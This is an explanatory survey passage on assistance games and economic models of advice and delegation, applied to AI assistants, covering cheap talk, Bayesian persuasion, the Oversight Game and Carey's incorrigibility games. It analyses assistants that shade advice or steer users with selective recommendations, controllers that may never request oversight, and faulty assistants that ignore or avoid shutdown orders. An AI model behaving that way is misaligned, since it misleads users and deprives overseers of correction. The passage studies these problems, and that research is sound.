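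Lazarski and Fisac tested the method without human participants, by computing the assistant's belief in the block game for a range of priors and levels of human reliability. The belief depends heavily on the assumed reliability. With the 20% prior, a block at the side raises the assistant's belief in the wide shape to about 71% if it assumes a teacher with reliability β = 5, but only to about 31% if it assumes β = 1, in which case it still builds the tall shape.

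A person who doesn't teach may also lose by working with this assistant. With the same prior and perfectly rational players, a teacher earns an average of 2 with it and 1.6 with the literal one, while someone who builds as though alone earns 1.2 with it and 1.6 with the literal one. Lazarski and Fisac answer this kind of concern by arguing that their assistant gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true of someone who knows how the assistant interprets her blocks, but the person who earns 1.2 doesn't know that her blocks send it a message.

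### Partners who only know each other

Even when everybody knows the goal, an assistant can fail because it wrongly predicts how its partner will act. Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why this works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones. In one small example of a competitive game, a program expects to score 3 against a perfect opponent and scores 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a matching common-payoff game, the program expects to score 8 with a perfect partner but scores 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

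Researchers tested assistants in a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. Both cooks know the payoff, so any failure comes from poor coordination. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing on five kitchen layouts and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the recordings. An assistant practiced with one model and was then tested with the other, which stood in for a new human.

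Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even a simple imitator. The assistant that had practised with a human model did much better. The pattern was weaker with real people, where that assistant did better than the self-play agents on most layouts but the difference was significant on only some. Practising with the human model still helped, even though the model predicted real people much less well than it predicted the stand-in.

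Later researchers trained assistants with a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method, CoMeDi, with 25 people on one Overcooked layout. It was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). But partners with different conventions may still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose varied training partners all aimed for the highest score, which meant making onion soup. When a human wanted to make tomato soup, the agent still added onions to her pot, which made the soup worthless. In an assistance game, the training partners have to vary in θ as well as in their conventions.

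### Simulated users for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to turn chatbot training into an assistance game. The messages would be the actions, and a written description of the user's task would be θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran an experiment with almost exactly this structure. A simulated user has a goal for the conversation, and the assistant sees only the user's messages. At the end, two judge models that also see the goal score the whole conversation. The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant (3 billion parameters), varying only the simulated user between copies.

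The simplest user was a language model told to play a human. A second version opened with a real person's message, and a third also had a personality trait, such as impatience. The last was a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, a test built from real conversations.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate over the original assistant |
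|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model with a real first message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model with a personality | 61.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% |

In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player won only 50.6% of comparisons with the original, although it had earned higher scores from its practice partner. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%. The first assistant's failure resembles the one in Overcooked. Role-playing models write clear, cooperative messages, so an assistant that practises with them rarely sees the confusing or frustrated messages people send.

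Using a larger role-playing model didn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the model behind the third version with one of 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rate on WildBench was 63.3%, below the 67.9% for the assistant trained with the 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned user. Enlarging the fine-tuned user to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate to 75%. The choice of simulated user mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where a good answer depends less on how the assistant deals with the person.

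Other researchers are building models specifically to imitate users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM-8b and reports that it behaves more like real users than a general assistant model playing a user does. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to write the next message and to evaluate the assistant from the user's point of view after each turn.

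More realistic messages don't guarantee a realistic θ. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, a language model read each recorded conversation and summarised what the person had wanted, and both the simulated user and the judges relied on that summary. If the summary left out something the person cared about, the assistant could get a perfect score without providing it.

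## When the assistant's aims differ from the human's

Every assistant discussed so far was meant to share its user's payoff. By contrast, economists who study advisers and employees usually assume that these people have aims of their own.

Suppose θ is now the strength of coffee the owner wants, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The machine's maker also sells beans and has built the machine to aim for a stronger cup, θ + b, where b is the machine's bias. If the machine brews strength a, the owner's loss is (a − θ)² and the machine's is (a − θ − b)². When b = 0, the losses are identical and this is an ordinary assistance game.

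With any other b, the coordinator from the earlier section no longer has a single total to maximise. The owner does best if the machine brews θ, the machine does best at θ + b, and the sum of their losses is lowest halfway between. Somebody has to decide how much the machine's loss counts before the coordinator can choose a plan. Even then, the plan may not be an equilibrium. If the owner honestly reports θ, the machine's best response is to brew θ + b, regardless of the plan.

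Giving the assistant more information can also hurt the human. Suppose a shopping assistant sets the price of a bag of beans and keeps the money. The bag is worth 6 or 10 to the shopper, with equal probability. An assistant that doesn't know which will charge 6, because that price always sells and earns 6, while a price of 10 sells half the time and earns 5 on average. The shopper then gains 2 on average. If the assistant learns what the bag is worth to her, it charges that amount and she gains nothing. In an assistance game, more information never lowers the shared payoff if the pair plays optimally.

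A machine can still defer to a rational human when its aims differ somewhat from hers. In the decaf example, the switch was worth 3 or −3 to the owner. Suppose the machine values the switch at that amount plus a gain of c for itself. Waiting changes the outcome only if she would refuse, in which case the machine gets 0 instead of c − 3. It therefore waits if c is below 3 and bypasses her if c is above 3, however likely it thinks she is to agree.

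### Three words for the strength of a cup

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of communication between people with different aims. The model is a cheap talk game, and in the coffee machine example the owner is the sender and the machine is the receiver.

She can't convey her exact taste. If the machine believed whatever number she gave, she would ask for a cup b weaker than she wanted. The machine would expect this and make the cup stronger, so she would ask for something weaker still. But she can convey roughly what she wants by saying which of several intervals her taste falls in.

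Suppose the intervals meet at the cuts t₁, t₂ and so on. When the machine hears that θ is between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ, it brews the midpoint plus b. An owner whose taste is exactly at the cut tᵢ must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or people just next to the cut would change their message. The two cups must therefore be equally far from tᵢ, which makes tᵢ their average:

tᵢ = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + b + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 + b ]

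Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) − 4b

Each interval is 4b shorter than the one before. The intervals for weak coffee are the longest because the owner is always tempted to claim she likes weaker coffee than she does, so such a claim can convey less information.

With b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 shorter than the last. Three intervals that add up to 1 have lengths of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, so the cuts are at about 0.53 and 0.87. A fourth interval would need a negative length. The machine brews 0.32 when the owner says "weak", 0.75 for "medium" and 0.98 for "strong".

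Her expected loss has two parts. The machine doesn't know where in the interval her taste lies, which adds the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or 0.0159. It also brews 0.05 too strong on average, which adds b², or 0.0025. The total is about 0.018. In general, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, which gives these results:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Her loss with that many | Her loss with no communication |
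|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.041 | 0.093 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.101 | 0.123 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.146 |

At b = 0.25 she conveys nothing, although she and the assistant still agree that people who like strong coffee should get a stronger cup. Small biases also harm her, mostly by limiting the detail she can convey. A cup that is 0.01 too strong would by itself reduce her payoff by only 0.0001, but the lost detail reduces it by another 0.0033. For small b this second loss is roughly b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves it, while the direct loss falls to a quarter.

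*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) summarises the general theory. Under broad assumptions, the number of intervals has an upper limit, and there is an equilibrium for every number up to that limit, including one in which the message conveys nothing. Under one further condition, which the leading examples satisfy, both players do better with more intervals, and the limit rises as their aims converge. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects some statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.

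Most of the owner's loss comes from each side second-guessing the other. Suppose the designer fixes the machine's response so that it always adds 0.05 to the owner's number. The owner can then ask for 0.05 less than she wants and get exactly the right cup, unless she wants one weaker than 0.05. Her expected loss falls from 0.018 to about 0.00004, and the machine's falls from 0.0159 to about 0.0025. But this works only if the machine is committed to the rule, because a machine free to choose its response would notice that she was understating and add 0.1.

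### Taking advice or handing over the decision

Often the assistant has the information and the human makes the decision. Suppose the owner orders the beans for next month, but only the machine can determine how much the household will need. This amount, s, is again uniform between 0 and 1. Her payoff is highest if she orders s, and the machine's is highest if she orders s + b.

The machine has an incentive to overstate s, so each interval is 4b longer than the one before. With b = 0.05, the machine can report that s is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The owner orders the midpoint of the reported interval, and her loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she ignored the machine.

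She could also let the machine place the order. It would order s + 0.05 every time, giving her a loss of b², or 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of her loss from listening to the machine and ordering herself. Keeping the decision avoids the machine's bias but loses most of the detail in its information, and here losing the detail hurts her more than the bias would.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this holds more generally. A principal prefers handing the decision to a better-informed agent over asking for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large compared with her uncertainty. In the beans example, she should hand over the decision whenever the machine can tell her anything useful, and even for slightly larger biases. The limit is a bias of about 0.289, where b² equals the 1/12 she would lose by deciding alone. Above that, she should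 ignore the machine.

#### Vetoes and limits

Dessein finds that keeping a veto as a safeguard typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. To see how this can happen in the beans example, suppose the machine proposes an order, and the owner can either accept it or cancel it and get no beans.

If the machine has seen that she needs 0.07, it would like to propose 0.12, and she would rather have 0.12 than nothing. But if 0.12 were the smallest order she accepted, the machine would also propose it after seeing any need between 0.01 and 0.07. Her average need when it proposed 0.12 would be 0.04, so she should cancel. The smallest order she can accept is 4b, or 0.2. In the resulting equilibrium, she gets nothing when she needs less than 0.05, and 0.2 when she needs between 0.05 and 0.15. When she needs more than 0.15, the machine orders 0.05 more than she needs, as it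 would without a veto.

Her loss is b² + 6b³, or about 0.0033, compared with 0.0025 if she gives up the veto. She gains a little when she cancels, but loses more because the assistant inflates its small proposals to get them accepted. This problem doesn't arise in the original off-switch game, because the human knows what the proposal is worth to her and the assistant has no reason to make a worse one.

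A limit set in advance works better than a veto. Bengt Holmström, who introduced the delegation problem in the 1970s, proved that the best rule in examples like this one is to let the agent choose freely within an interval. Here the owner should let the machine order anything up to 1 − b, or 0.95. Her loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.0023. The limit matters more when the bias is large. At b = 0.3, unrestricted delegation produces a loss of 0.090, which is worse than the 0.083 from ignoring the machine, but a limit of 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.054. With the right limit, the machine's knowledge is useful up to a bias of 0.5.

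#### When advice does better

These comparisons take what the adviser knows as given. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let an expert choose what to learn when his ideal action and the decision-maker's are only partly aligned. An expert who will make the decision himself learns only which action is best for him. If he has to persuade the decision-maker instead, she will give less weight to advice based on that information, so in some of these problems he gathers information that is equally useful to both, and communication does better than delegation. A shopping assistant with its own aims might research its commissions if it could place the order itself, but research the products if it had to convince the shopper.

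A second adviser can also help. In a model from *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one who is biased in the opposite direction. The senior official's filtering makes the junior one willing to reveal more. For some levels of conflict, the minister then does better by listening than by delegating, even though delegating would be better than hearing from the junior official directly.

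Sobel describes two other ways to get more information from biased senders. One is to consult two senders who both know the answer. Suppose two machines both do best when the owner orders 0.05 too much, and she always believes the lower figure. If one reports the truth, the other can't raise the order by exaggerating, so honesty is an equilibrium. But exaggerating by 0.05 is also an equilibrium, because neither machine gains by lowering its figure alone, and two copies of the same model might well exaggerate by the same amount.

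The other way is to ask the assistant for a comparison. An assistant that wants its owner to spend too much on everything may be unable to tell her credibly how much she needs to spend on beans or on filters. It may still be able to tell her credibly which of the two needs more money, because overstating one would mean understating the other.

Sobel points out that cheap talk conveys nothing if the sender would prefer the same action whatever it knew. An assistant that only wants its owner to buy as many beans as possible would always send whichever message led to the largest order, so she could learn nothing from the message.

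### An assistant that can bind itself

In the examples so far, the machine sees the facts and then decides what to report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses what kind of evidence to produce before seeing the facts, and who can't distort or hide the result.

In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its full outcome. The judge always acquits if the investigation reveals nothing, and convicts 30% of the time if it reveals everything.

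The prosecutor can double that. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. When it points to guilt, the defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

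A shopping assistant could treat its user the same way. If 30 of 100 products suit her, it could recommend those 30 and another 30 that don't. If she loses as much from a bad purchase as she gains from a good one, a 50% chance of a good one is just enough to make her buy. She knows that half of the recommended products suit her, and in that sense the recommendations are accurate.

With the machine that orders too many beans, commitment has the opposite effect. The owner orders the average amount she thinks she needs, so the machine's expected loss is her remaining uncertainty plus b². The machine can't change b², but it can reduce her uncertainty, so it would commit to telling her exactly what it sees. This is true however large b is, whereas without commitment a bias of 0.25 was enough to stop all communication.

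The prosecutor and the machine differ in what they gain from changing the receiver's beliefs. The prosecutor gets the same payoff from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the machine wants a larger order when the household needs more. Kamenica and Gentzkow study cases in between with a lobbyist whose preferred policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω is the best policy for society and ω* is a fixed target of his own. Whatever the value of ω*, he commissions a study that reveals everything if α is above one half and no study if it is below.

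The table compares the arrangements for the bean order, all with a bias of 0.05.

| Arrangement | Owner's loss | Machine's loss |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the machine | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| She listens, then decides | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| The machine orders, but she can cancel | 0.0033 | 0.0006 |
| The machine orders | 0.0025 | 0 |
| The machine orders, up to 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |
| The machine is bound to report exactly what it sees | 0 | 0.0025 |

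The owner does best when the machine can't choose its report. The machine also does better this way than when it can choose what to advise, though given the choice, it would still prefer to place the order.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of commitment among people and firms, such as drug trials that a company must register before it enrols anyone. They also show that the outcomes are the same if the sender is free to withhold results, as long as the receiver knows what test it ran and can verify any claim it makes. For an AI assistant, a record of its searches that it can't edit might meet these conditions.

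Verification alone can be enough if the sender's bias always points in the same direction. Suppose a bean supplier's assistant always wants a shopper to pay more, and the beans are equally likely to be of grade 1, 2 or 3. It can show her the grading certificate or say nothing, but it can't forge one. If she assumed that silence meant an average grade, the assistant would show every grade 3 certificate. Silence would then mean grade 1 or 2, so it would show the grade 2 certificates as well. She can therefore infer from silence that the beans are grade 1. Sobel attributes this argument to Grossman and Milgrom. The argument depends on the shopper assuming the worst when the assistant says nothing.

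### Interests that overlap in part

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a single number measures how far apart the players' interests are. Real interests can conflict in some states and match in others. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example with three states. In each of states 1 and 2, the receiver's best action is worth 10 to her but only 2 to the sender. A third action is worth 10 to the sender and 8 to her in both states. In state 3, their interests match completely.

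The sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. After the first message, guessing which action is ideal would give the receiver only 5 on average, so she takes the action worth 8. If the sender told her which of the two states it was, she would take her ideal action, and the sender's payoff would fall from 10 to 2. The sender therefore has a reason to be vague, whereas in the common-interest signalling games, two preferences shared a message because there were too few buttons or the players had settled on a poor code.

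In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) studied how often a given level of common interest is enough for communication. They generated random games with three equally likely states, three possible actions and separate payoffs for sender and receiver. They measured common interest by how similarly the two players ranked the actions in each state, from 0 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They sampled 1,500 games at each level and searched for equilibria in which the receiver's action depended on the state, which can happen only if she uses information from the signals.

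The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. Each player's stakes also mattered. If one action is always best for the receiver, she can ignore the sender. If the sender always wants the same action but the receiver's best action varies, the two can sometimes reach a compromise.

A few games had informative equilibria even when the players ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state. This table shows one example, with the sender's payoff first in each cell.

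| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **Action 2** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| **Action 3** | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In this equilibrium, the sender uses one signal in state 1 and another in state 3, and chooses between them by coin toss in state 2. The receiver takes action 1 after the first signal. She would prefer action 3 if she were sure of state 1, but there is a one in three chance of state 2, where action 3 would give her nothing. After the second signal, she takes action 2 two thirds of the time and action 3 otherwise. Her actions carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

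But the information benefits neither player. The sender's average payoff is 3 and the receiver's is about 3.33, and both would get exactly the same payoffs if the receiver ignored the signals and always took action 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call this equilibrium fragile because the receiver can stop using the signals without losing anything. The game also isn't one of total conflict, since action 1 in state 1 gives both players 5, close to the most either can get. An assistant can therefore be informative without sharing its user's aims or being useful to her.

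### When a gain for the assistant is safe for the human

These models mostly come from economics and biology. *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati at Stanford, applies a related idea to AI agents. They start with a trained agent that may be unsafe and that nobody can modify. As in the warehouse game, a controller in the assistant's role either plays each action the agent proposes or asks the human, who either trusts or oversees. Here the two choose at the same time, and the human can change what the agent does only if the controller asks and she oversees.

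Overman and Bayati look for a condition under which the human never loses when the assistant benefits from more autonomy. They use *Markov potential games*, in which a single function Φ tracks every player's incentives. When one player changes policy, that player's expected total payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. The totals can then be written as

assistant's payoff = Φ(πᴬ, πᴴ) + Uᴬ(πᴴ)

human's payoff = Φ(πᴬ, πᴴ) + Uᴴ(πᴬ)

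where πᴬ and πᴴ are the two policies. The assistant can't affect its own extra term Uᴬ, but it can affect the human's, Uᴴ. Suppose it switches from asking to playing in some state and gains 2. Φ must have risen by 2 as well. If Uᴴ rose by 0.5 because the human was spared an interruption, she gains 2.5. If Uᴴ fell by 3, she loses 1.

The second case is the dangerous one, and Overman and Bayati exclude it by assuming that Uᴴ never falls when the assistant switches from asking to playing (the *ask-burden* assumption). Under both conditions, any such switch that benefits the assistant can't harm the human. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption already contains much of the result. The assumption could fail if the human learns something useful each time the assistant consults her and Φ doesn't include that gain.

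The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same payoff. This makes Uᴬ and Uᴴ zero, and the theorem is then trivially true. Overman and Bayati also describe a version that meets both conditions without a shared payoff, based on a strict shutdown rule.

They also give bounds for payoffs that are only approximately shared. If the two players' expected totals never differ by more than δ, and the assistant gains more than 2δ by playing instead of asking, the human gains too. If each player's payoff at every step is a shared amount plus a private one no larger than κ, a switch that benefits the assistant can lower the human's total by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This loss can be large over a long period. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 40.

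#### Asking before the lava

In their first experiment, they trained an agent to cross a grid and then put lava on its usual route. The shared payoff subtracted 50 for entering lava, 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing and 0.05 for each step. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so her corrections were random safe moves. At first the agent entered lava in about 15% of cases, and after 2,500 rounds of training it never did. Both players ended up intervening in 28% of steps, down from about half. In another version with separate, unequal penalties for asking and overseeing, the players also learned to avoid the lava completely.

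Because this is a potential game, players who each improve their own policy are certain to approach an equilibrium, but it may not be a safe one. If the human always trusts, asking changes nothing and lowers the payoff by 0.1, so the assistant should always play. If the assistant always plays, overseeing is equally pointless, so the human should always trust. The agent then walks into the lava every time, with a penalty of 50 to both players, and neither can raise the payoff by changing only their own policy. Overman and Bayati prove that if a safe pair of policies exists, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight and that neither player can improve on without making it unsafe, but this doesn't guarantee that the players will find it.

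The second experiment used 144 scenarios adapted from ToolEmu, a test for AI agents that use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks for smart-lock access for guests without making clear who the guests are or how long they will stay. Two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, were trained, one as the assistant and the other as the human. Overman and Bayati report that this reduced safety violations. They leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

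### Whether a designer can simply choose the payoff

Defenders of the shared payoff can draw on the argument by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in the first section and reply that designers can avoid this problem. The coffee machine was biased because its maker wanted to sell beans, and another maker could have set b to zero. Overman and Bayati take a similar view of their controller, treating the conditions of their theorem as specifications that designers can meet by setting the right penalties.

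The objection is that designers choose what a system is rewarded for during training, but training doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue the same thing afterwards. Suppose a maker trains a coffee machine to match what customers want, and measures this by ratings from tasters who like their coffee 0.05 stronger than customers do. The machine will make coffee 0.05 stronger than customers want, though nobody intended this. If the tasters have the same tastes as customers but only try medium cups, the maker can't tell from their ratings whether the machine makes strong coffee too strong.

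The lava experiment is a simple example of the second problem. The training reward was suitable for everything on the original grid, and the agent learned to do well by it, but the grid had no lava, so training couldn't teach the agent to avoid it. In the Minecraft experiments, an assistant trained with PPO on the exact shared payoff learned to place no blocks. These experiments show that writing down the right payoff isn't enough to get an assistant that maximises it. They are not examples of the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model, because neither system had an aim that conflicted with its user's.

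*The Oversight Game* doesn't settle the dispute either. It can place a controller around an agent with unknown aims, but it assumes that the controller has learned the shared payoff. The human can step in only if the controller asks, which a controller with aims of its own might never do. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the incentives that lead an assistant to ask, and they intend their model for people who trust an agent too much or can't keep up with it.

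The defence is right about the theory, because the theorems about assistance games don't depend on how anyone would build such an assistant. Whether they apply to a particular system depends on the system itself, not on what its designer intended. Tests can reveal a constant bias like the coffee machine's, if the testers know what the right cup would have been. They are much less likely to reveal a bias that appears only in untested situations.

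A designer who can't rule out a bias in the machine that orders beans can limit how much it orders. If the machine is unbiased, a limit of 0.95 raises the owner's expected loss by about 0.00004, because she occasionally needs more. If it has a bias of 0.05, the limit lowers her expected loss by about 0.00017. The limit is therefore worth setting if the chance of such a bias is more than one in five.

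## When the assistant is wrong about the payoff it should share

The coffee machine in the last section made its owner's coffee too strong because its maker had given it a different aim. A machine can also fail when its aim is exactly what its owner wants. It infers her payoff from a prior, a payoff formula and a model of how she behaves, and if any of these is wrong, it maximises a payoff that isn't hers. Modellers call this *misspecification*.

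Misspecification matters most when it makes an assistant too confident. In the decaf example, with payoffs of 3 and −3, the machine did best to wait for its owner if she was less likely to be wrong than it was. If the evidence makes it 60% sure that she wants decaf, it should wait if she makes mistakes less than 40% of the time. If a faulty model makes it 99% sure, it will wait only if she makes mistakes less than 1% of the time. The table shows the results for an owner who makes mistakes 10% of the time, when the machine should be 60% sure.

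| | Machine that is 60% sure | Machine that is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate for going ahead | 0.6 | 2.94 |
| Its estimate for waiting | 1.5 | 2.67 |
| What it does | Waits | Goes ahead |
| Her actual expected payoff | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The overconfident machine calculates that not waiting will gain her 0.27, but she loses 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of misspecification on their off-switch game to future work.

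### A prior that leaves out the truth

If the assistant assigns the human's true preference a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the assistant sees. More evidence can then make the assistant more confident in a false preference.

Suppose the machine in the café example thinks its owner prefers either espresso or milky coffee, with equal probability, and assumes β = 1. In fact she only likes tea, which the café doesn't sell, so she picks a coffee at random. Over 100 days she orders 55 espressos and 45 milky coffees. The 45 milky coffees cancel out 45 of the espressos, and the other ten make the machine 99.995% sure that she prefers espresso. In general, after 100 random orders, there is a 62% chance that the machine will be more than 99% sure of one preference or the other.

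The designers could have prevented this if they had anticipated that someone might like both coffees equally and had given that possibility just 1% of the prior. After the same 100 orders, the machine would have assigned a probability of about 96% to her liking both equally.

### A payoff without the features that matter

A payoff formula can also leave out something the person cares about. Suppose the machine's formula covers only the taste of the coffee, and the owner cancels her 6 a.m. espresso because the grinder wakes the baby. The machine can interpret this only as a mistake or as a sign that she doesn't like espresso. In the second case, it may switch to milky coffee, which uses the same grinder and would still wake the baby.

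*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a more extreme version, in which a self-modifying agent discards concepts it doesn't need for a narrow goal. If it discards the concept of consent, it will treat corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. This is a theoretical prediction, and the paper doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

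*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out when leaving a feature out of the assistant's objective does serious harm. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the assistant's objective includes only some of them. The person always wants more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so getting more of one eventually means getting less of another. An assistant that keeps optimising will then take resources away from the attributes its objective omits.

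For example, suppose a coffee machine's scores for speed and quietness can add up to at most 10. The owner's payoff is √speed + √quietness, but the machine's objective includes only speed.

| Speed | Quietness | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the machine's changes help her, so its objective would look fine in an early test. The harm in this example is limited, because a machine with no quietness is still worth 3.16. If her payoff were log(speed) + log(quietness), it would fall without limit as quietness approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's payoff arbitrarily low. This doesn't happen with every omitted feature. If quietness required no resources, for instance, the machine would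 have no reason to reduce it.

They also describe two remedies. The objective can cover the whole state of the world, for example by requiring the machine to leave everything else as it is, or the person can revise the objective as the work goes on. An owner who checked after every change could stop the machine at 5 and 5. Assistance games are supposed to encourage this kind of correction, but the machine has to wait for it.

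### A wrong model of the person

An assistant can have the right payoff formula and still misjudge how often the person makes mistakes. In the decaf example with an 80% chance that the owner wants decaf, suppose she makes mistakes 10% of the time but the machine's estimate is 30%. It goes ahead without her, for a payoff of 1.8, when waiting would have been worth 2.1. If she makes mistakes 30% of the time and the machine's estimate is 10%, it waits and gets 1.5, when going ahead would have been worth 1.8. Each error lowers the payoff by 0.3, but the first also takes the decision away from her.

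The way designers collect data can make people look less reliable than they are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person may be unable to say which of two answers is better, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate. If she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently the next time, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to the assistant. An assistant that treats her reversals as mistakes has less reason to defer to her, so they recommend models that allow for options she can't compare.

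Milli and Dragan warn that letting machines learn objectives may only replace the problem of specifying the objective with the problem of specifying the human. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show why data alone can't solve the second problem. They treat behaviour as the result of what a person wants and how she chooses. If both are unknown, any behaviour is compatible with any preferences.

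Suppose an owner always orders espresso. She may like it and choose well, dislike it and always choose the worse option, or not care and order it out of habit. The first two explanations fit the Boltzmann formula equally well, because reversing the signs of both β and the difference in value leaves every probability unchanged. The difference matters for an off switch, because a machine that believed she always chose the worse option would take an order to stop as a sign that it should continue.

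Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't work either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as possible. A realistic account of the person's preferences and biases is probably more complicated. The designer therefore has to add assumptions that behaviour can't confirm, such as that people usually choose what is better for them. That assumption is fairly safe for coffee but less so for gambling or cigarettes.

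An assistant with the right human model can still reach the inference ceiling from the block game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that this happens whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another.

### An assistant with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a series of games in which a faulty assistant ignores an order to shut down. The assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The preference parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action.

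There is a 10% chance that the assistant's payoff formula contains a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. With this error, the risky action appears to be worth either 2 or 54. The assistant still has the right prior over θ and learns from the human's recommendations. But the risky action looks better than the safe one for both values of θ, so nothing the assistant learns about θ can change its choice.

In 5% of cases, the formula is wrong, θ is 1, and the payoff is −50. These cases subtract 2.5 from the expected payoff. The payoff in every other case is at most 2, so the expected payoff is negative whatever the human recommends. With the best recommendations it is −1.05, so she would do better to leave the assistant off.

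Carey then adds an off state worth 0 and tries several ways of getting the assistant to use it.

| Design | What the faulty assistant does | Can she get a positive expected payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| It may decide whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 with a simple strategy |
| The same, but it can avoid the place where she can give the order | Avoids it | No |
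| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working assistant | No, the payoff is 0 |
| It instead gets what it would have earned by continuing, and avoiding the order reduces its payoff slightly | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but avoiding the order increases its payoff slightly | Avoids it | No |

In the third design, the assistant avoids the order because it knows she might give it by mistake. The last two designs compensate the assistant for being shut down, which should leave it no reason to resist. But whether they work depends on a trivial gain or loss, such as the benefit of reusing parts of the shutdown button.

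The earlier theorems about deference assume that the assistant has the right beliefs about θ and the right payoff formula, so they don't apply to these games. Carey also considers an assistant that obeys for a trial period and starts deciding for itself only if it has predicted the human's orders accurately. The trial catches some errors, but it misses an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it tries to perform either. That assistant predicts every order correctly, passes the trial and then does the wrong thing forever.

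If the worst outcome in Carey's first game were better than −29 and everything else stayed the same, the total would be positive and the assistant would be worth switching on, though it would still ignore the human. Adam Gleave, a co-author of the post discussed below, replies more broadly that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for those failures, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the payoff formula and the list of actions all being right. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately. The assistant would also need to have no reason to remove or avoid the module.

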